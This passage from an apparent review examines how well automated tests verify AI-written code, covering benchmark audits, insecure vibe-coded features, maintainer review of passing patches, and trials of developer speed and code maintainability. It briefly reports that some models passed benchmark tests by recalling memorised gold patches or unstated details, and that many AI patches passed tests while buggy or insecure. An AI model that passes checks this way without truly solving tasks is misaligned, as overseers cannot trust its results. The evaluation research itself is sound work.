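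These percentages are shares of the passing solutions. They are lower than f, the share of wrong attempts that pass, which the false-pass formula also uses. The 30 agents in *SWE-ABS* made 15,000 attempts, of which 3,959 failed the original tests and 2,184 passed them but failed the stronger ones. If both groups were wrong and the rest were right, the original tests passed 36% of the wrong attempts. Most passing patches were correct mainly because the agents were good at the tasks.

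### Tests that reject correct solutions

A test suite can also be too strict and fail a patch that does everything the issue asked for. This makes an AI system look worse than it is, whereas weak tests make it look better. As agents improve, overly strict tests account for a larger share of the remaining failures.

OpenAI examined 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%, or about 82 tasks. Since OpenAI picked tasks that the model often failed, that rate does not apply to the other 362. Even if those 362 were all sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be very difficult or impossible to solve fairly.

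Most of the flawed tests required a detail that the task description did not mention. For instance, one task was to make a tool read type hints, which are notes in Python code about what kind of value to expect. The tests tried to import a function named `get_annotation`, the name the original developer had chosen, so a solution that used any other name failed. Other tests covered work that the description left out. A SymPy pull request had fixed three problems, and its tests checked all three, but the task description mentioned only one.

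By then, some AI systems were passing such tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not mention, and the model's written reasoning referred to a later version of Django that had added a parameter of that name. OpenAI also got models from three companies, including OpenAI itself, to reproduce details of gold patches or task descriptions from memory. The tasks and their solutions are public, so they can easily end up in training data. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Epoch AI still publishes results for SWE-bench Verified but labels it "Flawed".

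SWE-Bench Pro has longer tasks, with more detailed descriptions written by people. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of these tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. An automated filter had picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents examined these, with a researcher making the final judgement, and found 200 broken. Five engineers also reviewed each task and found 249 broken. The engineers gave weak tests as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

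Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) then repaired the benchmark in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, changing or removing 480 of the 731 tasks. Of these, 403 had faults that can make a correct solution fail, such as an unstated requirement or a problem in the grading program. Only 56 had weak tests or gave away part of the solution. In one removed task, the agent had to build a cache, which stores data for reuse. The tests covered only error handling, so a cache that never stored or returned anything would have passed.

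The best system scores 99.4% on the 642 remaining tasks, so nearly all of the strongest agents' apparent failures came from problems with the benchmark. The benchmark is still useful for comparing weaker or cheaper systems, but it can hardly distinguish between the leading ones.

The new version offers less assurance about false passes. Dan and colleagues ran four agent set-ups on every task but investigated only the attempts that failed. They looked for weak tests by having a language model compare each task's description, tests and gold patch. When they confirmed that a task had weak tests, they almost always removed the task instead of writing better tests. On a sample of 150 tasks from the original SWE-Bench Pro, *SWE-ABS* strengthened the tests about as often as on SWE-bench Verified. Some of the solutions behind the 99.4% may therefore be wrong in ways the tests do not cover.

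The repair also indicates how much work it takes to make automatic checks trustworthy. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on 200 suspicious tasks, or about two hours per task. Each time they rewrote a description, another engineer who had not seen the original task or its solution wrote code from the new description alone, to confirm that it contained enough information to pass the tests. A company is unlikely to put that much work into the tests for a routine change.

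### Code that works but is not secure

Even good tests of what a program should do may not show what an attacker could make it do. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured this difference with a benchmark called SusVibes. "Vibe coding" means describing the software one wants to an AI agent and accepting the result with little review.

Each task was based on a feature, such as a function that verifies passwords, in which human programmers had once left a security hole that they later fixed. The researchers deleted the feature from the code and asked an agent to write it again. The request described what the feature should do but did not mention security, since people who ask for features this way often don't know the risks. The researchers then ran two sets of tests written by the project's developers, one for the feature's normal behaviour and one for the security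 hole. The 186 tasks cover 79 types of weakness.

The best of 12 combinations of agent and model, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code in 57% of the tasks. The code was both working and secure in 11.8% of the tasks, so about four in five working solutions had a security hole. Telling the agents about likely weaknesses made the code more secure but reduced the share that worked by about 7 percentage points.

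Every task involves a feature whose first human version had a vulnerability, so these rates do not carry over to ordinary code or show that people do better. Claude 4 Sonnet is a 2025 model, and newer ones may do better. The more lasting finding is that the ordinary tests revealed little. The average task had 67 tests of normal behaviour, and by design the original insecure code passed all of them. Someone had to know about the weakness to write the three or four tests that could detect it.

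### What maintainers would merge

A patch can be correct and secure but still not worth keeping. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study in which software maintainers judged patches that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests.

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. Two work on scikit-learn (a machine learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one on pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 AI patches for 95 tasks. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. METR mixed in 47 gold patches, which people had written and the projects had merged.

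The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would, and METR did not tell them who or what had written each one. They could accept a patch or request changes, giving the main reason for any request. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any.

Maintainers accepted only 68% of the gold patches, all of which had once been good enough to merge. METR used this figure to adjust the models' acceptance rates for the strictness and inconsistency of the reviews. For example, if maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, METR divided this by 68% and reported 50%. Patches that failed the automatic tests counted as rejected. To check that assumption, maintainers looked at some failed patches for 27 tasks and found that the tests had rejected a valid solution in only one task.

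After the adjustment, merge rates averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. It ranged across the three projects from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

METR also checked whether the maintainers were rejecting good patches over minor problems. The maintainers had estimated how close each patch was to being mergeable, and METR counted every patch above 80% as a success. About 85% of the gold patches passed this lower threshold, but the AI patches still did about as badly relative to their test scores as they had under the stricter standard, which suggests that many of them needed more than minor fixes.

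The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches fell into three main groups. Some patches did not solve the problem or had bugs, some broke other code, and some were of poor quality, for example because they were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. The mix varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that did not solve the problem. With Claude 4 Opus, many patches that would earlier have failed the tests had only quality problems, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly in quality. GPT-5 was considerably weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

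The patches rejected for bugs and breakages were false passes that maintainers caught by reading the code. Those rejected for quality had maintainability problems, which SWE-bench's tests were never meant to measure. Maintainers also recorded how long each review took and how long they would have needed to write the patch themselves, but METR's write-up gives neither figure.

Each agent in METR's comparison had one attempt and got no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. The gold patches had gone through that process, and the 68% adjustment does not correct for it. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of producing patches that maintainers would accept, and it thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems.

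The reviews were also artificial in some ways. The usual automated checks did not run, so maintainers had to trust METR that the patches had passed their tests. The issues were old, so a maintainer might have recognized a gold patch. A maintainer might also have guessed from a patch's style that an AI system wrote it. The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from September 2025, so the share of passing patches that maintainers would reject may be quite different today.

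The evidence is weak on how the gap between merge rates and test scores changed over time. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is compatible with no difference. In scikit-learn, the gap seemed to be closing.

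METR had also compared tests with human review in a smaller 2025 study, which covered 18 tasks and one model and used METR's own staff as reviewers. Its tasks were much harder, and their human solutions changed more than 500 lines of code on average, compared with about 17 in the later study. The later study is stronger evidence because it used real maintainers, hid the code's authorship from them and measured how often they rejected human work. But its changes were small, and a coding agent may now submit far more than 17 lines at once. METR suggests that the gap between passing tests and passing review may help explain why AI tools slowed developers down in its 2025 speed trial.

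### From benchmarks to ordinary development

None of these audits can measure how often false passes survive ordinary development, because nobody merged the patches or put them into use. Working projects have checks that the benchmarks lack. Many run their whole test suite on every pull request, which would have stopped the 7.8% of patches that Wang and colleagues caught this way. Half of the 22 wrong patches in their hand-checked sample would still have reached a reviewer. In the METR study, maintainers caught some faults that tests missed, but the study did not compare their verdicts with the results of stronger tests, so the number of wrong patches they accepted is unknown.

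In other respects, the benchmarks have better checks than ordinary work does. Developers who had already solved the problem wrote the tests, and the agent does not see them. When a company asks an agent for a new feature, the only tests may be ones the agent wrote itself. SWE-bench's 12 projects are also popular libraries with long-established tests, while an internal tool that three people use may have hardly any tests.

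The harm from a false pass also depends on whether anyone runs into the fault. The Django patches without the password conversion work for everyone whose password is stored as text, and a team could use one for years without trouble. A security hole may also go unnoticed for years, until an attacker finds it. To learn how often teams merge wrong code that passed its tests, and how much harm it does, researchers would have to follow merged changes for months or years and trace later faults back to them. They would still miss faults that nobody noticed or reported.

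## Randomized trials of developer speed with AI tools

If tests miss many faults, developers who use AI have to spend time finding and fixing them, which offsets some of the time they save writing code. Researchers can measure the net effect with a trial that randomly assigns who may use AI or which tasks they may use it on. The two groups should then be alike on average, so the tools are the most likely cause of any difference in speed. The result depends heavily on when timing stops, because a trial that stops timing as soon as the code passes its tests leaves out code review and any later repair.

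### Trials that found gains

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known early trial, which took place in May and June 2022, just before GitHub Copilot's general release. Three of the four researchers worked for GitHub, which makes Copilot, or its parent company Microsoft. The researchers hired 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript. They gave Copilot to 45 of the programmers, while the other 50 worked without it but could search the web. All the programmers could see the 12 tests that the server had to pass, and timing ended when their code first passed all 12.

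In the trial by Peng and colleagues, 35 people in each group finished. Those with Copilot took an average of 71 minutes and those without it took 161, a reduction of 55.8%. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 21% to 89%. Pay fell from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours, and nobody reviewed the code. A programmer who accepted Copilot's suggestions without reading them therefore lost nothing as long as the tests passed. The researchers did not examine code quality, which they say AI could raise or lower.

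In the summer of 2024, Google ran a trial with a more realistic task, reported in *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024). Google gave 96 of its engineers an unfinished change of ten files and 474 lines, and asked them to turn it into a service that records messages from a made-up product. The engineers knew Google's systems but had not seen this code before. Half could use three AI features: one completed code as they typed, one adjusted code they pasted, and one wrote edits from a description in ordinary language. The task again ended when all the tests passed, with no review.

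The engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, against 114 for the others. After adjusting for seniority and other differences between the engineers, Paradis and colleagues estimated that AI reduced the time by 21%. The interval runs from a 40% reduction to a 3% increase, so the tools may have made no difference. Engineers who coded for at least five hours a day seemed to gain more from AI, though this could be chance. Paradis and colleagues suggest that people who work with code all day may be better at verifying and editing what the tools produce.

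Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, studied ordinary work instead of a set task. Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer had each given Copilot to randomly selected developers before the rest, at various times between September 2022 and December 2023. The researchers counted the pull requests each developer completed per week.

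Many developers who were offered Copilot did not sign up. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those with access did so in the first two weeks, although reminders later raised this to 42.5%. A simple comparison between the groups would therefore average the effect of using Copilot over many developers who had access but didn't use it. Cui and colleagues instead attributed the difference between the groups to the additional people who used it. For example, if the group with access completed 10% more pull requests and its share of users was 40 percentage points higher, the estimated effect on each additional user would be 10% divided by 0.4, or 25%.

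Across 4,867 developers at three companies, Copilot increased completed pull requests by an estimated 26%, with a standard error of 10 points. The estimates for the individual companies were 27%, 18% and 54%, and only Microsoft's was clearly different from zero. Accenture had also abandoned an earlier trial after layoffs affected 42% of the participants. That trial's estimate was negative but very imprecise, and including it lowers the overall estimate to 21%.

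A completed pull request has usually been through review, so this measure captures more than a passing test does. But it leaves out the reviewer's time, and a later repair would count as extra output if submitted as a new pull request. The evidence on quality was mixed. At Microsoft, reviewers approved a somewhat larger share of the pull requests from Copilot users. At Accenture, Copilot users attempted almost twice as many builds, but the build success rate fell by 17%. They may have accepted suggestions and relied on the computer to find the errors.

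The August 2026 review *Vibe Coding* describes the 26% increase in output at the three companies as roughly half of the original Copilot figure, which was a 55.8% reduction in time. The gap is wider when both are measured as output. Someone who needs 55.8% less time for each task can do 2.26 times as many in a day, an increase of 126%. Google's 21% reduction in time is equivalent to about 27% more output, almost the same as the result from the three companies.

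### METR's trial with experienced developers

Unlike these trials, one that METR ran between February and June 2025 timed experienced developers on real tasks in projects they knew well. The trial, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, the projects were ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for five years.

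Each developer listed bugs to fix, features to add and other work they wanted to do anyway, mostly in tasks of up to two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. These were among the best tools at the time. The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with it forbidden.

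The developers submitted their work to the project as usual, and another developer typically reviewed it. The recorded time covered everything the original developer did to make the change ready to merge, including revisions after the review, but not waiting for the review, the reviewer's work or repairs after merging. METR paid the developers $150 an hour, so they did not earn more by rushing.

Allowing AI made the tasks take 19% longer, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. To reach this figure, Becker and colleagues fitted the equation

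log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast) + error

where "AI" is 1 if they allowed it and 0 otherwise, and "forecast" is the time that the developer expected to need without AI. The ratio of the time with AI to the time without it, for tasks with the same forecast, is e^β, or about 1.19. This adjustment matters because the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, with an average forecast of 116 minutes against 106. A simple comparison of average times would have shown a slowdown of 34%.

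The result held up under several checks. The developers recorded their own times, but using the lengths of their screen recordings instead gave nearly the same estimate. About 12% of the tasks had not gone through review by the end of the study, so the researchers had to estimate the time for later revisions. Extreme assumptions about those tasks moved the estimate only to 14% or 23%. The sample was small, though, and Becker and colleagues point out that 16 people working on mature open-source projects do not represent developers in general.

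### Felt and measured speed

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would reduce their time by 24%. After the study, they estimated that the reduction had been 20%. Outside experts were even further off. Economists predicted a 39% reduction, and machine learning researchers predicted 38%.

The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would be long and which short, and they had some idea of where AI would help. AI did not slow them down on the third of tasks for which they expected the largest gains. But they misjudged the average effect, which is hard to notice because nobody does the same task both with AI and without it.

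AI may also have made the work feel easier. Several participants told Becker and colleagues that working with AI took less effort, though others noticed no difference. After the study, 69% kept using Cursor. One participant, the only active maintainer of a program that imitates a web browser, later wrote about his nine tasks with AI and ten without. He enjoyed the challenge of getting the agent to do repetitive work with as little help as possible, and working this way felt quicker, but when he reviewed his notes, he found a lot of wasted time.

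Developers can also underestimate the benefit. In the Copilot trial, they guessed that the tool had made them 35% more productive, well below the measured effect. Perhaps a simple task that ends as soon as the tests pass gives AI fewer opportunities to waste time in ways people forget. A developer's impression of having saved time is weak evidence that they did. A false impression may also cause harm, because people who think a tool is helping will keep using it on tasks where it isn't.

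### How much of the slowdown was checking

METR staff watched 143 hours of screen recordings and labelled what the developer was doing in steps of about ten seconds. After removing faulty or otherwise unsuitable recordings, they had 84 hours from 74 tasks, 44 of which allowed AI. When AI was allowed, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking up information than on tasks where it wasn't. They spent about 9% of their time reading and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it. They also spent some time writing prompts and were idle slightly more often.

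As a rough calculation, suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it. The work that METR labelled as reading and cleaning up AI output takes 9% of the 119 minutes, or about 11, which is more than half of the extra time. Without that work, the task would still take 108 minutes, and without the time spent waiting for the AI as well, it would take just under 104. So the tools would not have saved time even if their output had needed no checking.

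The 9% probably understates the time spent checking. Testing and debugging were labeled separately, so the figure may leave out time developers spent running the program to see whether the agent's code worked. Developers also accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggested changes, and the time they spent prompting for, waiting for and checking the rest was wasted. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then undid all the changes and wrote the code himself. In exit interviews and surveys, 75% of developers said they read every line of AI-generated code, 56% said they often had to make major changes to it, and all of them said they had to modify it.

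AI may also have made the finished code need more work after review. Developers spent an average of 15 minutes on revisions when they were allowed AI and 9 minutes when they were not. The difference could easily be due to chance, and Becker and colleagues saw no obvious difference in the quality of the pull requests.

Checking took a larger share of programmers' time in an earlier study of autocomplete, *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022). In the study, 21 programmers did short coding tasks with GitHub Copilot. Immediately afterwards, each watched a recording of their session and labelled what they had been doing or thinking at each moment. Thinking about and verifying Copilot's suggestions took 22.4% of the time, more than any other activity, while writing new code took 14%. Activities that existed only because of Copilot, including waiting for suggestions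 and correcting them, took about half of the session.

In a study by Mozannar and colleagues, participants accepted 34% of Copilot's suggestions, sometimes before checking them properly. Some did this to see the code in the editor's usual colours, and others to see what Copilot would suggest next, because it often suggested a function one line at a time. They later edited 53% of the suggestions accepted this way, compared with 18% of those they had checked first. Measuring only how long a suggestion stays on the screen before the programmer accepts it misses this later work. The study's method, which includes it, nearly doubled the estimate of time spent dealing with Copilot.

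Several things could explain why this share is so much higher than METR's 9%. Copilot offered a suggestion almost every time the programmer paused, and half of the participants had never used it before. The programmers could also report what they were thinking, while METR's staff could see only the screen. Nobody in the Copilot study worked without AI, so the study cannot show whether checking took more time than the suggestions saved. By Amdahl's law, instant checking would have made those sessions at most 1.29 times as fast.

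### Other causes of the slowdown

Becker and colleagues considered 20 possible explanations and found evidence for five: the developers were too optimistic about AI, they knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complicated, the AI's output was unreliable, and the AI lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. They caution that the evidence for each explanation is only suggestive, because dividing 246 tasks into smaller groups leaves little data per group.

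Several of these explanations concern checking. When an agent often makes mistakes, the developer has more output to read and throw away. When it lacks information about a project's unwritten rules, a developer who knows them must find each violation. One participant described a line of code that had to stay because of an old compatibility problem. He knew about the data that made the line necessary, but the model lacked that context, which was hard to explain in a prompt.

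The maintainer of the browser program had similar trouble when he asked an agent to write many tests. The agent ignored the conventions of the project's many existing tests, such as linking each test to the bug it covered. He checked each result and improved his instructions until the agent could produce three or four good tests in a row, but then it would go wrong again in some strange way. He thought these details would hardly matter in a small new project, but consistency was important in one with a million lines.

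AI was more useful when the developers knew less about a task. The slowdown was larger on tasks they rated as familiar and on those that required little outside information. A developer who already knows what to write gains little from having AI write it, but still has to read the result. By contrast, one developer estimated that AI saved him three hours the first time he had to use Git hooks, which are small programs that run automatically when someone records a change.

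The researchers also found evidence against some popular explanations for the slowdown. The developers used leading models, they rarely broke the rules about AI, and those who did all their work in similar editors had about the same slowdown. Inexperience with Cursor is harder to rule out. Developers showed no clear improvement during their first 50 hours of use, but the one developer with more than 50 hours worked faster with AI.

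### The second trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025, as agents such as Claude Code and Codex were becoming common. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the results were unreliable and that they would have to change the method.

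For the returning developers, tasks with AI took 18% less time, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, tasks with AI took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference, but METR (2026) believes both results probably understate the benefit, because the developers and tasks that stood to gain most from AI were often missing from the study.

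Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said in surveys that they had left out some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. Another completed none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to do tasks they disliked.

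Agents also made it difficult to measure how long a task took. Suppose a developer gives an agent a bug to fix, works on something else for 40 minutes, and then spends 20 minutes checking the fix. If she records an hour, she ignores the other work she did. If she records 20 minutes, she ignores the effort of switching between tasks. With several agents running at once, she might finish far more in a day even though no single task became quicker. The first trial avoided most of this problem because developers usually watched the agent work on one task at a time.

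One alternative is to measure whole days. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) divided each day into ten-minute periods and counted those in which a staff member typed at least one message to an agent, counting each period once no matter how many agents were running. It then compared the total with an estimate of how long the same work would have taken without AI. This solves the problem of overlapping tasks, but the time without AI is never observed, and the method misses periods when a person reads an agent's code without typing, so it could leave out much of the checking.

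METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. It bases this on conversations with participants and on the gaps in the data, and describes the data as only very weak evidence for the size of the change. METR's later summary, *Progress Report* (2026), states this more confidently, referring to "material acceleration". An increase seems plausible, since the returning developers went from a slowdown to an apparent gain. But they were ten people who chose to come back, and they worked on different tasks for lower pay.

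In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an independent analyst who goes by TFD (2026) estimated how much the missing data might matter. AI reduced the time by 6% across all the tasks in METR's public data. The reduction was 12% on tasks for which the developer had expected to save at least an hour, and 25% for the developer who benefited most. If half of the relevant work was missing and resembled the most favourable cases in the data, the overall reduction would be about 20%. TFD chose assumptions that favour a large effect, but the effect on tasks that nobody submitted remains unknown and could lie far outside the range in the data, as it would for a task that AI shortens from 20 hours to two.

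Giving everyone the same task prevents participants from holding back tasks they would hate to do without AI. METR tried this in a pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026. Participants had eight hours of working time to make a program that trains an AI model run faster. They were randomly assigned either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or its newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. The study compared two AI models, so it does not update the 19% figure. The task was also unusually easy to check, because anyone can time a program.

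Bennett (2026), in *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, registered a one-day trial at a company in India. The trial may provide the next evidence on fixed tasks. Developers will add features to a document-management program using AI models of different strengths. The same models will also attempt every task alone, which should help separate what the developers contribute from what the AI can do by itself.

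### Why the results differ

The table shows the main results converted to the change in time per piece of work. For the three companies, the conversion assumes that developers' working hours and the size of their pull requests stayed the same.

| Trial | Work | When it counted as finished | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | A small new program | 12 visible tests passed | 56% less |
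| Paradis and colleagues | Unfamiliar code at the developers' own company | All tests passed | 21% less |
| Cui and colleagues | Everyday work at three companies | Pull request completed | About 21% less |
| Becker and colleagues | Real tasks in familiar projects, early 2025 | Ready to merge after review | 19% more |
| METR | Real tasks in open-source projects, late 2025 | Developer reported it complete | 18% less (returning), 4% less (new) |

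The largest gain came from the task that was easiest to check. The freelancers knew exactly what their program had to do and could find out within moments whether it worked. A simple web server is also a common exercise, so Copilot had probably learned from many examples. METR's developers had to pass tests, but they also had to satisfy a reviewer and their own sense of how the project should look in five years, so much of their checking went beyond the tests.

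Familiarity with the code explains only part of the difference. Developers at Microsoft and Accenture presumably knew their own code too, yet they completed more pull requests with Copilot. In METR's second trial, many of the new participants came from smaller and younger projects, where AI should have been more useful, but their estimated gain was smaller than the returning developers'. Both estimates are imprecise, so the difference between them may be due to chance.

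The company trials may also overstate the gain because they count pull requests. Becker and colleagues object that developers with AI may split the same work into more pull requests. METR avoided this problem by having developers define their tasks before they knew whether they could use AI. Cui and colleagues reply, in effect, that each company has its own customs about what belongs in a pull request, and that these customs change slowly. Neither side has the data on pull request size that would settle the question.

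The trials also tested different tools. The company trials used autocomplete, whereas METR's developers often used an agent, and in early 2025 an agent's output was often not worth the effort of checking. As agents improve, developers can discard less of that output. METR measured the 19% slowdown with early-2025 tools and developers who knew their projects exceptionally well, so it is a poor guide to developers' speed at the end of 2026.

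All of these trials measured the author's time or output, and reviewers appear only indirectly. At Microsoft, pull requests from Copilot users received an estimated 23% more comments, but with a standard error of 28 points, the estimate is too imprecise to show whether reviewers had more to do. If AI lets an author finish sooner by passing more of the checking to a colleague, the trial records a gain even when the team saves no time. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found in repository records from 718 firms that code review held back some of the gains from agents, which suggests that this concern is real. The trials also ended too early to count any hours spent months later on faults that both the author and the reviewer had missed.

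## Experiments on understanding and maintaining AI-assisted code

A speed trial measures how long a developer takes to write code, but somebody else often has to change that code later. If an AI tool halves the time it takes to write the code for the online shop's return policy but repeats the number 30 in several files, the trial's results include the time saved but not the hour that a successor later spends finding every copy.

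An experiment can measure how hard AI-assisted code is to maintain by using two sets of developers. In the first set, some developers build a feature with AI and others build it without. The researchers then randomly assign the finished programs to the second set, who extend them without knowing whether AI was used. If AI-assisted code is harder to change, the developers who inherit it should take longer or leave the program in a worse state.

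### Handing the code to someone else

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports the first randomized trial of this kind, which was preregistered. Of the 151 people who completed it, 95% were professional developers. They played consultants whose client wanted improvements to RecipeFinder, a small web application for finding recipes. The researchers had deliberately given it clumsy code, incomplete tests and a bug. The client asked for code that was easy to read and maintain, but didn't say what that meant.

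In the first phase, participants fixed the bug and added a filter for the total time a recipe takes. They produced 39 solutions with AI tools, mostly GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT or Cursor, and 37 without. In the second phase, 75 other developers added a filter for the cost per serving. Each worked without AI on a stranger's solution, chosen at random. Forty received AI-assisted code and 35 received code written without AI. In both phases, a solution counted only if it passed acceptance tests.

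Besides time, Borg and colleagues measured how productive the second developers felt and how much of the program the tests ran. They also used CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that falls when a file contains patterns known to make code hard to follow, such as long chains of conditions.

| Result of the second phase | Inherited AI-assisted code | Inherited code written without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median completion time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
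| Average CodeHealth | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median share of lines that tests ran | 70% | 70% |
| Average self-rated productivity (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 4.06 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in time ran from 90 minutes less with AI-assisted code to 38 minutes more.

Borg and colleagues also did a Bayesian analysis, which combines the data with stated assumptions about which effects are likely. It estimated that code from habitual AI users took 13% less time to extend, with plausible values ranging from 46% less to 33% more. The probability that such code was quicker to extend was 76% under neutral assumptions but below 40% under pessimistic ones, so the data were not enough to show whether it was. Programs that habitual AI users had started also had slightly better CodeHealth, by 0.10 points, and this held under all the assumptions.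 The first developer's skill in Java made a bigger difference, 0.16 points.

Developers who inherited AI-assisted code were more likely than those who inherited code written without AI to make an already complicated function worse (55% against 31%), but also more likely to simplify one enough that it no longer counted as complicated (20% against 9%). Borg and colleagues concluded that the results showed no consistent signs of harm to maintainability.

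In the first phase, the median time was 30.7% shorter with AI. But the developers who used AI were those who already preferred to work that way, so this was not a randomized comparison.

### What the trial could have missed

Borg and colleagues wanted at least 128 people in the second phase but had 75. This gave them an 80% chance of detecting a large difference (about two thirds of a standard deviation) but only a 17% chance of detecting a small one. The results therefore don't rule out that AI-assisted code takes substantially longer to change. At the unfavourable end of the interval, each change would take 38 minutes longer, or 22% of the 173-minute median. If AI had saved the developer who first wrote the code an hour, two such changes would cancel the saving. At the favourable end, each change would take 90 minutes less.

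The timings were also noisy. Almost half the participants took breaks, so the researchers mostly relied on those people's own estimates of how long they had worked. Many participants were out of practice with Java or had trouble setting up their computers. One reported an hour and a half in total but said the code changes had probably taken less than five minutes. With so much time spent on other things, a difference in how easy the inherited code is to change is hard to detect.

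The researchers invited about three developers for each solution in the second phase, and two thirds of those assigned never submitted a valid solution of their own. The trial would have missed the worst cases if bad code had caused these dropouts, but roughly a third of developers finished in both groups, so there is no sign that AI-assisted code made developers more likely to drop out.

RecipeFinder, the program used in the trial, had only about 2,000 lines, so a newcomer could read all of it in an afternoon. The typical change in the second phase added fewer than 100 lines. In a system with a million lines, a developer may not discover that a function already exists elsewhere, and the harm from duplicating it may take years to appear. The trial covered one handover, soon after the code was written, and did not examine security.

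CodeHealth is also a poor measure of excess code, because it is an average and does not fall just because a program grows. Four of the AI-assisted solutions added more than 2,000 lines each, while no unassisted solution added more than 660. The longest, at 10,788 lines, consisted mostly of comments, tests and a large styling library, and it had the second-highest CodeHealth of the first phase. Borg and colleagues consider the volume of code the greater danger, and cite a study of real GitHub projects in which complexity rose after teams adopted Cursor.

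The trial took place in late 2024, and nobody gave an agent the whole task. The second developers also had to work without AI, which is now unusual. An agent might help a newcomer navigate a large program, or it might add to the code that nobody has read.

The lead researcher works for CodeScene, which sells the tool that calculates CodeHealth, and three others work for a consultancy that offers AI-assisted development. Registering the methods in advance and publishing the data made it harder for these interests to affect the result.

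### Explaining one's own code

Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Understanding?*, tested whether people could explain code they had produced themselves, an ability the paper calls code ownership. Borg and colleagues had tested whether developers could work with someone else's code. The 69 participants in the 2026 study were 47 students, 8 researchers and 14 professional developers. Each did two programming tasks of up to 75 minutes, one with AI and one without, in random order. One task was to write a new program and the other was to extend or improve an existing one. The professionals, for example, wrote a program for managing gift lists and added features to the game Snake.

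After each task, OpenAI's o1 model read the participant's code and wrote questions about it, such as where the program calculated the total length of each game, or why the participant had chosen a particular approach. Participants had 20 minutes to answer and could look at their code, but could not use AI or search the web. The researchers threw out about a tenth of the questions as trivial or unclear, then graded the answers without knowing which tasks had been done with AI.

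Participants' median score for task completeness was 84 out of 100 with AI and 35 without it. But they answered a median of 87.5% of questions correctly with AI, compared with 100% without it. After adjusting for experience, task and code length, Martin-Lopez and colleagues estimated that AI lowered the chance of a correct answer by 6 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 1 to 11.

This loss is modest, but it may be an underestimate because so many people without AI already had perfect scores. It was largest on the task where AI helped most, writing a test suite from scratch. With AI, median completeness on that task rose from 42.5 to 100, while the average share of correct answers fell from 93% to 55%, but only about a dozen students did it. Among the professionals and researchers alone, the estimated effect was about the same as for all participants, but with 22 people it was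 far from statistically significant.

The questions differed between participants because they depended on each person's own code. Two researchers rated the difficulty of 100 questions without knowing which condition each came from, and found almost no difference between conditions. Participants took a median of 14 minutes to answer after using AI and 11 minutes without it, but this difference disappeared when the researchers compared only each person's first task.

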